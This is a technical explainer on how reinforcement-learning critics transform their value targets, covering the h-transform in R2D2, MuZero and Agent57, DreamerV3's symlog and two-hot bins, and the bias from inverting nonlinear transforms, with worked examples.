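
### One training step

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.997 and ε = 0.001 takes an action, receives a reward of 10 and reaches a new state. The critic's highest raw output for any action there is 9.15. The training code then does the following:

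1. It inverts the raw output: h⁻¹(9.15) = 100.
2. It adds the reward in return units: 10 + 0.997 × 100 = 109.7.
3. It transforms the sum: h(109.7) = 9.63.
4. It trains the network to bring its raw output for the original state and action closer to 9.63.

R2D2 uses the same procedure with several rewards. In the second step, it sums the next n discounted rewards and multiplies the inverted output by γⁿ.

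Because h always increases, the action with the highest raw output also has the highest predicted return, so the agent can choose actions without inverting h. It can therefore play well even while an observer misreads its values by a factor of ten or more.

### Why the optimal policy survives in deterministic environments

Pohlen and colleagues prove that compressing the targets doesn't change which actions the agent prefers when the environment is deterministic, meaning that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same reward and next state.

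Write Q*(s, a) for the highest return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. These optimal values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now apply h to both sides. On the right, replace Q* by h⁻¹(h(Q*)), which is the same number:

h(Q*(s, a)) = h(r + γ max h⁻¹(h(Q*(s′, a′))))

The right-hand side is the target that the training step would compute for a critic whose raw outputs were h(Q*). Such a critic already matches all its targets, so h(Q*) is a fixed point of training, and applying the inverse of h to it gives the true optimal values.

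The critic also converges to this fixed point, at least if it can represent any set of values exactly. In a deterministic environment, each transformed update applies h⁻¹ to the outputs, performs an ordinary update and applies h again. The h at the end of each update cancels the h⁻¹ at the start of the next, so n transformed updates are equivalent to applying h⁻¹ once, performing n ordinary updates and applying h once. Ordinary updates converge to Q* for any γ below 1, so the transformed updates converge to h(Q*).

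In stochastic environments, the fixed point may differ from h(Q*), and Pohlen and colleagues prove convergence only for discounts γ below ε/(½ + ε). With their ε of 0.01, that limit is about 0.02, but they used a discount of 0.999. They acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work. The limit is so low because it covers the worst case, in which a huge penalty almost exactly cancels a huge future value. Convergence at ordinary discounts is therefore plausible, but their theorem doesn't prove it.

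### What happens to the discount

A reward of 1 per step gives values of 100, 333 and 1,000 at γ = 0.99, 0.997 and 0.999. With ε = 0.001, the transform maps these to raw outputs of 9.15, 17.6 and 31.6, which reduces the tenfold ratio between the first and last to about 3.5. With ε = 0.01, the ratio would be about 4.

Unlike PopArt, the h-transform leaves the offset in the raw output, but it compresses the offset along with the differences between states. For the three-state loop from the first section, with ε = 0.001, the raw outputs are as follows.

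| γ | Raw output for A | Raw output for B | Raw output for C | A minus B, raw | A minus B, return units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.49 | 2.17 | 2.32 | 0.32 | 2.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.20 | 9.10 | 9.15 | 0.10 | 2.01 |
| 0.999 | 31.66 | 31.62 | 31.64 | 0.034 | 2.00 |

State A is better than B by about 2 in every row, yet the gap in the raw output shrinks almost tenfold. The transform h multiplies a small difference between two large values by its slope at those values, and the slope falls as the values grow. Each tenfold increase in the horizon therefore shrinks the raw gap by a factor of about three. Someone comparing only raw outputs might conclude that the critic with the longest horizon barely distinguishes the states, although its predictions separate them as well as the other critics' do.

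The horizon can't be inferred from the size of the raw output either. If every reward in the loop were ten times larger, the raw outputs at γ = 0.99 would be close to 31.6, as they are with the original rewards at γ = 0.999, but the gap between A and B would be 0.34 instead of the 0.034 at γ = 0.999. Even after inversion, both critics give values near 1,000, so distinguishing a long horizon from large rewards requires knowing the discount.

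The same distortion occurs within a single critic. If an agent's expected return rises by 10 points, the raw output rises by 0.50 when the return was 100, but by only 0.06 when it was 10,000. A graph of raw outputs over a game therefore makes events look less important when the agent is doing well. Inverting each output before plotting removes this distortion.

### Tests at a long horizon

Pohlen and colleagues trained Ape-X DQfD with a discount of 0.999 when most Atari agents used 0.99. They tested it on 42 games. It beat the average human player on 39 of them with the usual network and on 40 with a slightly larger one. The best earlier agent in their comparison did so on 32.

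The enlarged network also had a higher median score, at 702% of human performance compared with 421% for Ape-X DQN, the agent it builds on. But with the usual network, the median was only 339%. Pohlen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, with decent play on more games but lower peak scores on some. They also ran 128 copies of the game in parallel, whereas Ape-X DQN ran 360.

These scores don't show how much h contributed, because the agent had other new components. One of them, a temporal consistency loss, addresses a problem with long horizons. As γ approaches 1, two successive states with no reward between them have almost the same value. An update that raises the prediction for the first state tends to raise the prediction for the second too. The next target depends on that second prediction, so errors can compound. The h-transform doesn't prevent this, and for large values it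 brings the raw outputs of neighbouring states even closer together. The temporal consistency loss penalizes any update that changes the prediction for the next state.

Pohlen and colleagues removed one component at a time on six games (Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Hero and Kangaroo). Without the transform h, training on the true rewards stayed stable, but the scores were significantly worse. Without the temporal consistency loss, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance eventually collapsed, and the program often crashed with numerical errors. Removing the demonstrations severely hurt performance on the games with rare rewards.

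In this agent, h improved the scores, but the temporal consistency loss made a discount of 0.999 workable. This is a little surprising, because h was meant to keep learning stable by compressing the targets. Six games are a small sample, though, and DQfD, an earlier agent that learned from demonstrations, already did well on two of them.

Pohlen and colleagues also replaced h with PopArt. The agent learned some games but did significantly worse overall. They suggest the demonstrations may be the reason. A quarter of every training batch came from an expert's play, so the network saw highly rewarding states from the start, and updates made before PopArt's statistics had adapted could have changed the weights catastrophically.

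This explanation is plausible, since PopArt with a β of 0.0001 still allows normalized targets as large as 100, which could badly disrupt a new network. They didn't test it, however, and these runs lasted only 40 hours. Unfamiliarity with PopArt probably didn't cause the poor result, since van Hasselt and Hessel, who had helped develop it, co-wrote the paper. The result is best taken as evidence about agents that learn from demonstrations, and it doesn't show that a fixed transform is better in general.

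### MuZero's value head

MuZero chooses actions with a tree search. It tries out sequences of actions inside a learned model of the game, and its critic estimates the value of the situations they lead to. In Atari games, MuZero uses h with ε = 0.001 and a discount factor of γ = 0.997, as R2D2 does. Its network outputs a probability for each of 601 bins, one for every whole number from −300 to 300, instead of outputting the transformed value as a single number.

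To train such an output, the agent has to turn each target into a set of probabilities. MuZero uses two-hot encoding, which represents a number as weights on the two nearest bins, chosen so that the bins' weighted average equals the number. Schrittwieser and colleagues give the example of 3.7, which becomes a weight of 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4. MuZero applies this encoding after the square-root transform, so a target return of 100 first becomes h(100) = 9.15, and then a weight of 0.85 on bin 9 and 0.15 on bin 10.

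The network learns to match these weights under a cross-entropy loss, which penalizes low probability on the target's bins. Schrittwieser and colleagues found this more stable than a squared error when rewards and values vary in scale.

The readout reverses the steps by averaging the bins, weighted by their probabilities, and then applying h⁻¹ to the average. Converting each bin to return units before averaging would give a different answer. With probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 on bins 9 and 10, the difference is tiny (100.1 instead of 100), but it grows when the network spreads its probability over distant bins.

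In return units, the bins are very unevenly spaced. The first two bins above zero represent returns of about 3 and 8, bins 9 and 10 represent 97 and 117, and the last two represent roughly 58,380 and 58,700. The weights let the network express values between those of the bins.

The critic can't predict a return above h⁻¹(300), which is about 58,700, so the code has to clip any larger target. This limit applies to the discounted return, not to the final score, so MuZero can still score over a million points in some games. At γ = 0.997, a steady stream of rewards reaches the limit only at about 176 points per step. Over the 27,000 decisions MuZero makes in a full 30-minute game, that would add up to a score of about 4.8 million.

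Retraining the agent at γ = 0.999 with the same bins would lower the ceiling to 59 points per step, or about 1.6 million per game. A single extreme reward can also fall outside the range. When the score counter in Asterix resets, the penalty of −1,000,000 transforms to −1,999, far below the lowest bin.

MuZero's predictions of the immediate reward use the same transform and the same 601 bins, so they need the same readout. Its critics for chess, Go and shogi don't use the transform, so how to read a MuZero critic depends on the game it was trained on. In these three games the only reward is the result (−1, 0 or 1), the discount is 1, and the network is trained with a squared error to predict the result directly.

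### A second normalization inside the search

After the readout, MuZero's values are in return units, but the tree search normalizes them again. At each node, the search follows the action with the highest sum of estimated value and exploration bonus. The bonus depends on the policy's probability for the action and on how often the search has tried it. The value and the bonus are of similar size in board games, where values lie between 0 and 1, but without this normalization the bonus would hardly matter in an Atari game with values around 1,000.

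MuZero therefore rescales each action value Q by the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far:

normalized Q = (Q − min)/(max − min)

Normalization turns action values of 1,001, 1,000 and 999 into 1, 0.5 and 0 if they include the highest and lowest values in the tree. Under the same condition, it turns 101, 100 and 99 into the same three numbers, so the offset is lost. Any constant factor in the rewards is lost too. Schrittwieser and colleagues chose this method because it requires no prior knowledge of how many points a game can give.

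The normalized values are hard to interpret outside the search that produced them. Values of 1,000.02, 1,000.01 and 1,000 become 1, 0.5 and 0, so an almost meaningless preference can look strong. The minimum and maximum belong to one tree and can change while the search runs, so converting a normalized value back to return units requires the minimum and maximum from the moment it was computed. The search uses normalized values only to select actions. It keeps the values in the tree and the estimate used for training targets in return units.

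A state with a predicted return of 100 can therefore appear in MuZero's code as 601 probabilities, as 9.15, as 100, or as a number between 0 and 1.

### Adding two transformed values in Agent57

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It learns from the game's own reward, called extrinsic, and an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It aims to maximize the extrinsic reward plus β times the intrinsic one, where β sets how much it explores. (This β is not PopArt's step size.) Separate networks predict the two returns, and each is trained on transformed targets.

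Since h isn't linear, adding two transformed values doesn't give the transform of their sum. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give the correct combination, which inverts both raw outputs, adds them in return units and applies h again:

Q = h(h⁻¹(Qₑ) + βh⁻¹(Qᵢ))

Here Qₑ is the raw extrinsic output and Qᵢ is the raw intrinsic output. If both are 9.15, each represents a return of 100. With β = 0.3, the combined return is 100 + 30 = 130, and its transform is 10.58. Adding the raw outputs with the same weight gives 9.15 + 0.3 × 9.15 = 11.9, which corresponds to a return of 161.

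They prove that training two networks and combining them this way is equivalent to training one network on the combined reward. Substituting the two updates into the formula cancels the inner h and h⁻¹, so the two rewards and the two discounted future values add up as they would without any transform. However, the proof averages over possible next states before applying h, while training on individual sampled transitions applies h first, so the equivalence is only approximate when the environment is random.

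Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, however, used the direct sum Qₑ + βQᵢ in their experiments, with both networks still trained on transformed targets. The direct sum can rank actions differently. Suppose one action has an extrinsic return of 100 and an intrinsic return of 0, while another has an extrinsic return of 60 and an intrinsic return of 100. With β = 0.3, the total returns are 100 and 90, so the first action is better. But the direct sums of the raw outputs are 9.15 and 9.62, so the second ranks higher.

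The Agent57 paper reports no difference in performance between the two versions on ten difficult games. It conjectures that the direct sum makes the agent pursue some nonlinear combination of the two rewards. Whatever the combination is, applying h⁻¹ to Agent57's summed output doesn't yield a return, so an interpreter has to invert the two networks' outputs separately.

The discount also varies within Agent57, which learns 32 policies, each with its own β and γ. The discounts range from 0.99 for the most exploratory policy to 0.9999 for the one that ignores the intrinsic reward. With a reward of 1 per step, the value would be 100 under the first discount and 10,000 under the second. The raw outputs would be 9.15 and 109, so a hundredfold difference in value would appear as a twelvefold difference in output.

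All 32 policies share the same pair of networks, which receive the policy's number as an input, so the same game screen can produce very different outputs under different policies. At the start of each episode, a separate algorithm picks the policy to follow, favouring those that have recently scored well. Its choice often shifts toward policies with longer horizons as training progresses. The critic's outputs may therefore rise over training more because the discount changed than because play improved. Logging the active policy alongside the outputs makes it possible to check for this.

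The paper's list of settings can mislead on both points. It calls h a "reward transformation", although h acts on returns, not rewards. It also gives a single discount of 0.997 for the extrinsic reward, apparently left over from the agent's predecessor, Never Give Up. The formula that assigns a discount to each of the 32 policies is elsewhere in the appendix.

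## Symlog targets and exponentially spaced bins in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 also passes its critic's targets through a fixed function, a logarithm that compresses large returns far more than the square root in R2D2 and MuZero. A return of a million becomes 13.8, compared with 1,999 under the h-transform with ε = 0.001.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an agent designed to use the same settings on very different tasks, from simulated robots to Atari and Minecraft. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) described it again. The two versions compute the critic's value from its raw output in different ways, so anyone interpreting a critic has to find out which version it follows.

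### Symlog and symexp

The function and its inverse are

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x|+1)

symexp(x) = sign(x)(e^|x| − 1)

Symlog treats positive and negative numbers alike, so it can handle negative returns, which an ordinary logarithm can't. It changes values close to zero very little. For example, 0.1 becomes 0.095.

The simplest way to use symlog is to train a network's output f with a squared error on the transformed target y:

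loss = ½(f − symlog(y))²

The readout is then symexp(f). DreamerV3 uses this loss to reconstruct numerical observations, such as the joint positions of a robot, but its critic uses the categorical method described below. (Both papers also say in one place that the squared loss trains the reward predictor. Elsewhere they assign it the same categorical method as the critic, and the list of changes from earlier Dreamer agents agrees.)

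Hafner and colleagues argue for symlog by listing problems with the alternatives. A squared error on large untransformed targets can make training diverge. Losses that grow more slowly, such as the absolute error, make learning stagnate. Normalizing by running statistics makes the targets move during training. Symlog also removes the need to truncate large rewards or, as PopArt does, to adjust the network's weights whenever a new extreme value appears.

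The argument about moving targets is weaker against PopArt, whose correction deals with that problem. Symlog is clearly simpler than PopArt, though, because it has no state to save with the network and no constant to look up, not even the ε of the h-transform.

### How a logarithm turns the horizon into an added constant

With a reward of 1 per step, the values at γ = 0.99, 0.997 and 0.999 are 100, 333 and 1,000. Symlog maps them to 4.62, 5.81 and 6.91, so a tenfold difference in value becomes a difference of about 50% in the output.

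For values well above 1, symlog is almost the same as ln, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

ln(average reward/(1−γ)) = ln(average reward) + ln(1/(1−γ))

Making the horizon ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the output, whatever the output was before. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect, so, as with the h-transform, we can't tell from the size of the output whether the horizon is long or the rewards are large. In tasks with large negative values, either change subtracts about 2.3 instead.

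The differences between states suffer more. The table shows the three-state loop again, this time under symlog.

| γ | Symlog of A | Symlog of B | Symlog of C | A minus B, symlog | A minus B, return units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.491 | 2.299 | 2.395 | 0.191 | 2.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.625 | 4.605 | 4.615 | 0.020 | 2.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.910 | 6.908 | 6.909 | 0.002 | 2.00 |

Under symlog, each tenfold increase in the horizon shrinks the gap between A and B about tenfold, whereas the h-transform shrinks it only about threefold. The slope of symlog at x is 1/(|x|+1), so at large values it is roughly inversely proportional to the offset, and a fixed difference in the output corresponds to a fixed percentage of the return. If the output is 0.1 too high, the return is about 10% too high, an error of about 11 at a return of 100 and about 1,050 at 10,000. Under the h-transform with ε = 0.001, the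 same output error would produce errors of about 2 and 17 in the return.

A network trained with the plain symlog loss at γ = 0.999 would need to be accurate to about a thousandth to distinguish the best state in the loop from the worst. Subtracting the average reward before training would avoid this problem, because symlog would then act on values near 1 and −1.

In some tasks, the critic's values are too small for symlog to compress heavily. If the reward were 0.001 per step, the three values would be 0.1, 0.33 and 1, and symlog would map them to 0.095, 0.29 and 0.69, which preserves most of the tenfold ratio. DreamerV3's Minecraft task is closer to this case. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, 0.01 for each heart of health it regains, and −0.01 for each heart it loses. With γ = 0.997, a milestone 1,000 steps away adds only 0.05 to the value.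 The critic's values there are small, and symlog barely changes most of them.

### The critic's training, step by step

DreamerV3's critic is a categorical critic. Its training data are mostly short imagined sequences of about 15 steps, which the agent's learned model of the environment generates. For each state in a sequence, the code does the following:

1. The network outputs one number, called a logit, for each of 255 bins.
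2. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum.
3. The readout averages the bins' positions, weighted by these probabilities. The positions are symexp of evenly spaced numbers from −20 to 20, so the average is already a value in return units.
4. The code builds a target in return units. It works backwards from the end of the imagined sequence, where it uses the critic's own value. At each earlier step, it adds the predicted reward to γ times a mixture of 5% the critic's value and 95% the target already computed for the next step. If the model predicts that the episode has ended, nothing after the reward counts.
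5. Two-hot encoding writes the target as weights on its two nearest bins.
6. A cross-entropy loss trains the network to match those weights.

These steps follow the 2025 version. The 2023 version specifies 255 bins, which is also the default in PyTorch's *SymExpTwoHot*, a reimplementation of the later scheme.

With 255 bins, the exponents are 40/254 ≈ 0.157 apart, so the distance between neighboring bins grows by about 17% at each step away from zero. One bin is at exactly 0, and the next three above it are at 0.17, 0.37 and 0.60. The last is at about 485 million, far above MuZero's limit of 58,700.

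A target of 100 falls between bins at 95.2 and 111.7, with weight 0.71 on the lower bin and 0.29 on the upper. States A and B in the loop at γ = 0.99, worth about 101 and 99, fall between the same two bins, and moving 0.12 of the probability from the lower bin to the upper one turns B's target into A's. The amount that has to move is 0.80 at γ = 0.9, 0.04 at DreamerV3's own discount of 0.997, and 0.013 at γ = 0.999. The categorical critic thus has the same difficulty with long horizons as the plain symlog loss, but it shows up as a small shift in probability.

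The horizon affects which bins hold the probability. Making the horizon ten times longer in a continuing task moves the probability about 15 bins to the right, as long as the values are well above 1, but doesn't make the logits larger. A single logit has no meaning on its own, since adding the same number to all 255 logits leaves every probability unchanged.

### Why large targets no longer cause large gradients

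With a plain squared error, the gradient at the output is the prediction minus the target. If the critic predicts 0 and the target is a million, the gradient is −1,000,000. Under the symlog squared error it is −13.8, and its magnitude still grows with the target.

With a softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient for each logit is the bin's predicted probability minus its target weight. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so no entry in the gradient can exceed 1 in size. An untrained critic gives every bin a probability of about 0.004. A target that falls exactly on a bin produces a gradient of −0.996 for that bin's logit and 0.004 for each other logit, whether the bin represents a return of 1 or 100 million.

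The last layer also doesn't need larger weights to predict larger returns, because the large numbers are in DreamerV3's fixed bin positions, which are used only at the readout. The second effect that van Hasselt and colleagues described therefore disappears too. Hafner and colleagues describe the gradient as fully decoupled from the scale of the signal.

However, the loss ignores the distance between bins. If the target is on the bin at 95, the cross-entropy depends only on how much probability the critic gives that bin, not on whether the rest is on the neighbouring bin at 112 or near a million. Someone reading a training log therefore can't convert the critic's loss into an average error in points.

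### How the readout changed between versions

Write e for the evenly spaced exponents from −20 to 20 and p for the probabilities. The two versions compute the value as follows:

2023: value = symexp(Σ pᵢeᵢ)

2025: value = Σ pᵢ symexp(eᵢ)

The 2023 version of DreamerV3 applies symlog to the target return and encodes the result on evenly spaced bins. To predict a return, it averages over the bins in symlog space and then inverts the symlog. The 2025 version encodes the return itself on exponentially spaced bins, so the average needs no inversion. Critics from the two versions can therefore have the same 255 outputs but predict different returns.

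The choice hardly matters when all the probability is on two neighbouring bins. For example, the weights for a target of 100 under the 2025 scheme would decode to 99.7 with the 2023 formula. But when the probability is spread over distant bins, the two results can differ by a large factor.

Averaging in return units creates a numerical problem because the outermost bins are so large. A probability of one in a million on the top bin adds 485 to the value. Hafner and colleagues start training with the last layer's weights at zero, which gives every bin the same probability. The positive and negative bins should then cancel to 0, but if the code adds them from left to right, the running total reaches about −13 million before it starts to rise. Adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 1 apart, so rounding can leave a new critic with a value visibly different from 0. In their 2025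 paper, they therefore recommend summing the positive and negative bins separately, from small to large, and then adding the two totals.

Both readouts are in use. PyTorch decodes by averaging in return units. The defaults in fishyrl, a small reinforcement learning library, match the older scheme, with bins from −20 to 20, symlog applied before encoding and symexp after averaging.

Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its reward and value outputs as symexp two-hot, with γ = 0.997. The later version of DreamerV3 uses the same name for its method, so the readout is presumably the average in return units. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, is harder to place. Hafner and colleagues mention that it borrowed DreamerV3's percentile return normalization, but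 that technique applies to the actor and doesn't determine how to read the critic.

The quickest way to tell whether the average still needs symexp is to look at the bin positions in the code. If they run from −20 to 20, symexp has to be applied after averaging. If they run from about −485 million to 485 million, the average is already the value. Applying symexp again would turn a value of 100 into a 44-digit number, an obvious error, but a value of 3 into 19, which could easily pass for a real prediction.

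### The actor's separate normalization

DreamerV3 rescales returns a second time when it trains the actor, the network that chooses actions. The actor's objective combines the return with a bonus for keeping its choices random, which encourages exploration. If returns are very large, the bonus has no effect, and if they are very small, it dominates. To use one fixed bonus for all tasks, the code divides by a scale S:

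weight of an action = (target return − critic's value)/max(1, S)

S is a running average of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each batch. The formula is from the 2025 version. The 2023 version divides the return without subtracting the critic's value.

The percentiles limit the effect of outliers. In a randomized environment, a few easy episodes can have far higher returns than the rest, and dividing by the full range would shrink the other returns too much. The lower limit of 1 is for tasks with rare rewards. Suppose an agent has not found any reward yet and its predicted returns vary between −0.01 and 0.01 through approximation error alone. Dividing by a range of 0.02 would scale this noise up to the size of real returns, and the agent would settle on arbitrary actions instead of exploring. With the limit, the code divides by 1 and the noise stays small. Hafner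 and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation for the same reason, since it is also close to zero when rewards are rare.

DreamerV3 avoids running statistics for the critic but can use one here because S is not part of any target that a network has to predict. When S changes, it shifts only the balance between reward and exploration, without making any prediction wrong.

S has no effect on the critic's value, so an interpreter of the critic can ignore it. The actor's weights, however, contain no trace of the offset. In the three-state loop with an accurate critic, S is about 2 at every discount, while the critic's values range from 10 to 1,000. Dreamer 4 removes even more information. Its policy learns only from the sign of the difference between the target return and the critic's value, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as one of 100, and Hafner and colleagues could drop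 the return normalization.

### Evidence from DreamerV3's own experiments

The 2023 paper tested the critic's parts by replacing them one at a time. Symlog predictions worked better than dividing rewards by a running standard deviation and clipping them at 10. Replacing the categorical critic with a plain symlog squared error hurt performance significantly. Hafner and colleagues had found that the categorical critic sped up learning most where rewards were rare. Replacing symlog with the h-transform while keeping two-hot targets made performance only slightly worse. For the actor, the lower limit of 1 was critical, and percentiles worked better than standard deviations on tasks with rare rewards.

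These comparisons covered only a few environments. The 2025 paper ran similar comparisons on 14 tasks and found that every technique helped on average. Two techniques for training the world model helped most, followed by return normalization and then the categorical prediction of rewards and values. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made no difference on others, so the results don't suggest that every agent needs a critic with exponentially spaced bins.

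BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks, tests sensitivity to reward size more directly, because five of its tasks also come in versions with rescaled rewards. The scores below are averages over those five tasks, calculated from Hafner and colleagues' results for each task.

| Agent | Normal rewards | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| DQN | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.89 | 0.60 |
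| PPO | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Actor-critic with recurrent network | 0.59 | 0.22 |

DreamerV3 has the highest score with rescaled rewards, and it loses much less than either version of DQN. PPO loses almost nothing, but it starts from a much lower score. DreamerV3's lead over PPO in this category therefore comes from being better at the tasks, not from handling the scale better. The comparison is also between whole agents, so it can't isolate the contribution of the critic's bins.

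### Moving the techniques into PPO

If symlog and two-hot targets are good general solutions, they should also help agents without a world model. Ryan Sullivan and colleagues tested this in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*. They added DreamerV3's techniques to a well-tested implementation of PPO and trained it on 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping, and on 35 simulated control tasks, using three runs per game and five per control task. They ran some experiments with a single technique added to ordinary PPO and others with all but one.

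On Atari with clipped rewards, PPO with all the techniques did about as well as ordinary PPO. With unclipped rewards, it did far better and recovered most of the performance that clipping gives. It did worse than ordinary PPO on the control tasks, where total rewards already lie between 0 and 1,000.

Symlog produced most of the benefit. Adding it alone greatly improved PPO on Atari games with true rewards, and it was the only technique whose removal hurt performance on Atari. It didn't help where returns were already moderate. Two-hot encoding seemed harmful almost everywhere. Removing it improved results on the control tasks, and PPO with both two-hot encoding and symlog did worse than ordinary PPO across the Atari games.

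Two-hot encoding may have performed poorly partly because of the choice of bins. In the experiments without symlog, Sullivan and colleagues spread 255 evenly spaced bins over −1,000 to 1,000 for Atari with clipped rewards. At their discount of 0.99, a clipped return can't exceed 100 in magnitude, so only about 25 of the bins lay within the possible range. They suspected that wide ranges hurt performance by leaving fewer useful bins. But this can't explain why two-hot encoding also failed when combined with symlog, which makes the bins much finer near zero. In Breakout, shrinking the range to 1 reduced the agent's performance only a little, which suggests that PPO can do well on that game with a rather inaccurate critic.

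The study also used DreamerV3's older readout, which applies symexp after averaging, because the later one had not yet appeared. Its conclusion about two-hot encoding therefore may not apply to exponentially spaced bins averaged in return units.

The evidence on percentile scaling is weaker still. Sullivan and colleagues found that it worked best alongside PPO's standard normalization, which divides the actor's weights by their standard deviation. If that division comes second, it cancels any constant factor applied before it, so the combination would do little more than the standard normalization alone.

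They tuned the settings by hand and with an automatic search, but neither improved the results, so the negative findings probably aren't due to careless tuning. They suggest that the techniques may matter more for learning a world model, or that DreamerV3's underlying actor-critic method is weaker than PPO and has more to gain. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) later gave the first suggestion some support. It reports that predicting rewards and returns by classification significantly improved a world-model agent learning from little data, in tests on Atari, simulated control and the survival game Craftax.

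## Why inverting a nonlinear transform need not give the expected return

A critic trained on transformed targets learns the average of the transformed returns. With a straight-line transform such as PopArt's, this equals the transform of the expected return. With a curved transform, the two can differ greatly if the return depends on chance, and then even the correct inverse with the correct ε gives the wrong expected return. The difference is called the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, which states that for a function that flattens as its input grows, the average of the function is never more than the function of the average.

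### A payoff with a 1% chance

Suppose a state leads to a return of 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise to 0, so its expected return is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Suppose also that the critic has trained for a long time on complete returns with a squared error, which is smallest when the critic outputs the average of its targets.

With the h-transform and ε = 0.001, the calculation is

h(1,000) = √1,001 − 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 31.64

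average target = 0.01 × 31.64 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.316

h⁻¹(0.316) = 0.73

With plain symlog targets it is

symlog(1,000) = ln(1,001) = 6.91

average target = 0.01 × 6.91 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.069

symexp(0.069) = 0.07

A categorical critic with bins in return units puts 99% of its probability on the bin at 0 and splits the remaining 1% between the two bins on either side of 1,000, so that their weighted average is 1,000. Its readout is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

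All three critics have reached the minimum of their loss, so more training wouldn't change these numbers.

### Averaging before or after the inverse

Inverting the transform gives the expected return if the transform is linear or if the return from each state is certain. Otherwise, averaging in the transformed space and then inverting leaves a gap between the result and the expected return. Converting to return units before averaging avoids this gap.

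| Scheme | Order of operations | Value of the 1% state |
|---|---|---|
| PopArt | linear, so the order doesn't matter | 10 |
| R2D2 | average, then invert h | 0.73 |
| MuZero on Atari | average the bins, then invert h | 0.73 |
| Plain symlog | average, then apply symexp | 0.07 |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | average the bins, then apply symexp | 0.07 |
| DreamerV3, 2025 | average bins already in return units | 10 |

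MuZero's bins don't prevent this error. Schrittwieser and colleagues read out predicted rewards in the same way, so MuZero would also predict an immediate reward of 0.73 for a 1% chance of 1,000 points.

Hafner and colleagues define the critic in the 2023 version of DreamerV3 as an estimate of the expected return. They suggest that categorical training helps when rewards are rare because the returns then have two separate peaks. But the gap between the critic's readout and the expected return is largest when those peaks are far apart.

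A categorical critic's probabilities still contain the information needed to compute the expected return. In the 1% example, MuZero's network puts 0.99 on bin 0, 0.0036 on bin 31 and 0.0064 on bin 32. Bins 31 and 32 represent returns of about 962 and 1,022, and weighting each bin's return by its probability gives an expected return of 10.0. R2D2 outputs only the number 0.316, which it would also output for a guaranteed return of 0.73, so the expected return cannot be recovered from its output.

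Plain symlog critics are still in use. *Horizon Imagination* (2026), which trains an agent inside a learned simulator of its environment, uses a squared error on symlog targets and applies symexp to the critic's output. It reports that this simple loss worked robustly with both frequent and rare rewards and at different reward scales. An agent can evidently perform well even when the full gap between the critic's inverted output and the expected return remains.

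The name of an algorithm doesn't settle which readout it uses. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *DreamerV3ValueLoss* offers two-hot training as an option, but its default is

(symlog(prediction) − symlog(target))²

Here the prediction is already in return units, because only the loss applies symlog to it. The code therefore has no inverse, but the prediction that minimizes this loss for the 1% state is again 0.07.

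The choice of loss can also add bias. Pohlen and colleagues trained Ape-X DQfD with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, limiting the influence of rare large targets. For the 1% state, the raw output that minimizes this loss is only 0.01, which decodes to about 0.02. The Huber loss would underestimate this state's value even without a transform, so a linear scheme gives the expected return only if the mean target minimizes the loss.

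### How the gap changes with the horizon

When an agent bootstraps, each training target contains the critic's decoded estimate for a later state, which already differs from the expected return. Training then averages these targets in the transformed space, which introduces the distortion again at every step with a random outcome.

Consider a continuing task in which every step pays 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. The true value is 10/(1−γ). A critic trained on one-step targets settles where its decoded value V satisfies

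h(V) = 0.01 × h(1,000 + γV) + 0.99 × h(γV)

Solving this equation for the h-transform with ε = 0.001, and the matching equation for symlog, gives the following decoded values.

| γ | True value | Decoded, h-transform | Decoded, symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 29.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 814 | 584 |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 9,799 | 9,513 |

As the horizon grows, the shortfall under the h-transform rises from 9 to about 200 but falls from 93% to 2% of the true value. The relative shortfall shrinks because the transform is almost linear across a payoff of 1,000 when the critic's values are near 10,000, but strongly curved when they are near 0. Episodic tasks with rare rewards have no large offset to keep values away from 0, so they are more prone to a large relative shortfall.

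The gap also breaks the relation between value and discount. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 should multiply the values in this task by ten, but the decoded values rise 27-fold under the h-transform and about 400-fold under symlog. Multiplying the decoded value by 1−γ should give the average reward of 10, but under the h-transform it gives 3.0 at γ = 0.9 and 8.1 at γ = 0.99. Someone might wrongly attribute these discrepancies to a poorly trained critic.

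Averaging a categorical critic's bins in return units no longer solves the problem either. At γ = 0.99, it would give the average one-step target, 10 + 0.99 × 814 = 816, which is still far below 1,000. Averaging this way removes the distortion added by the latest step, but not the distortion already in the estimates used to build the critic's targets.

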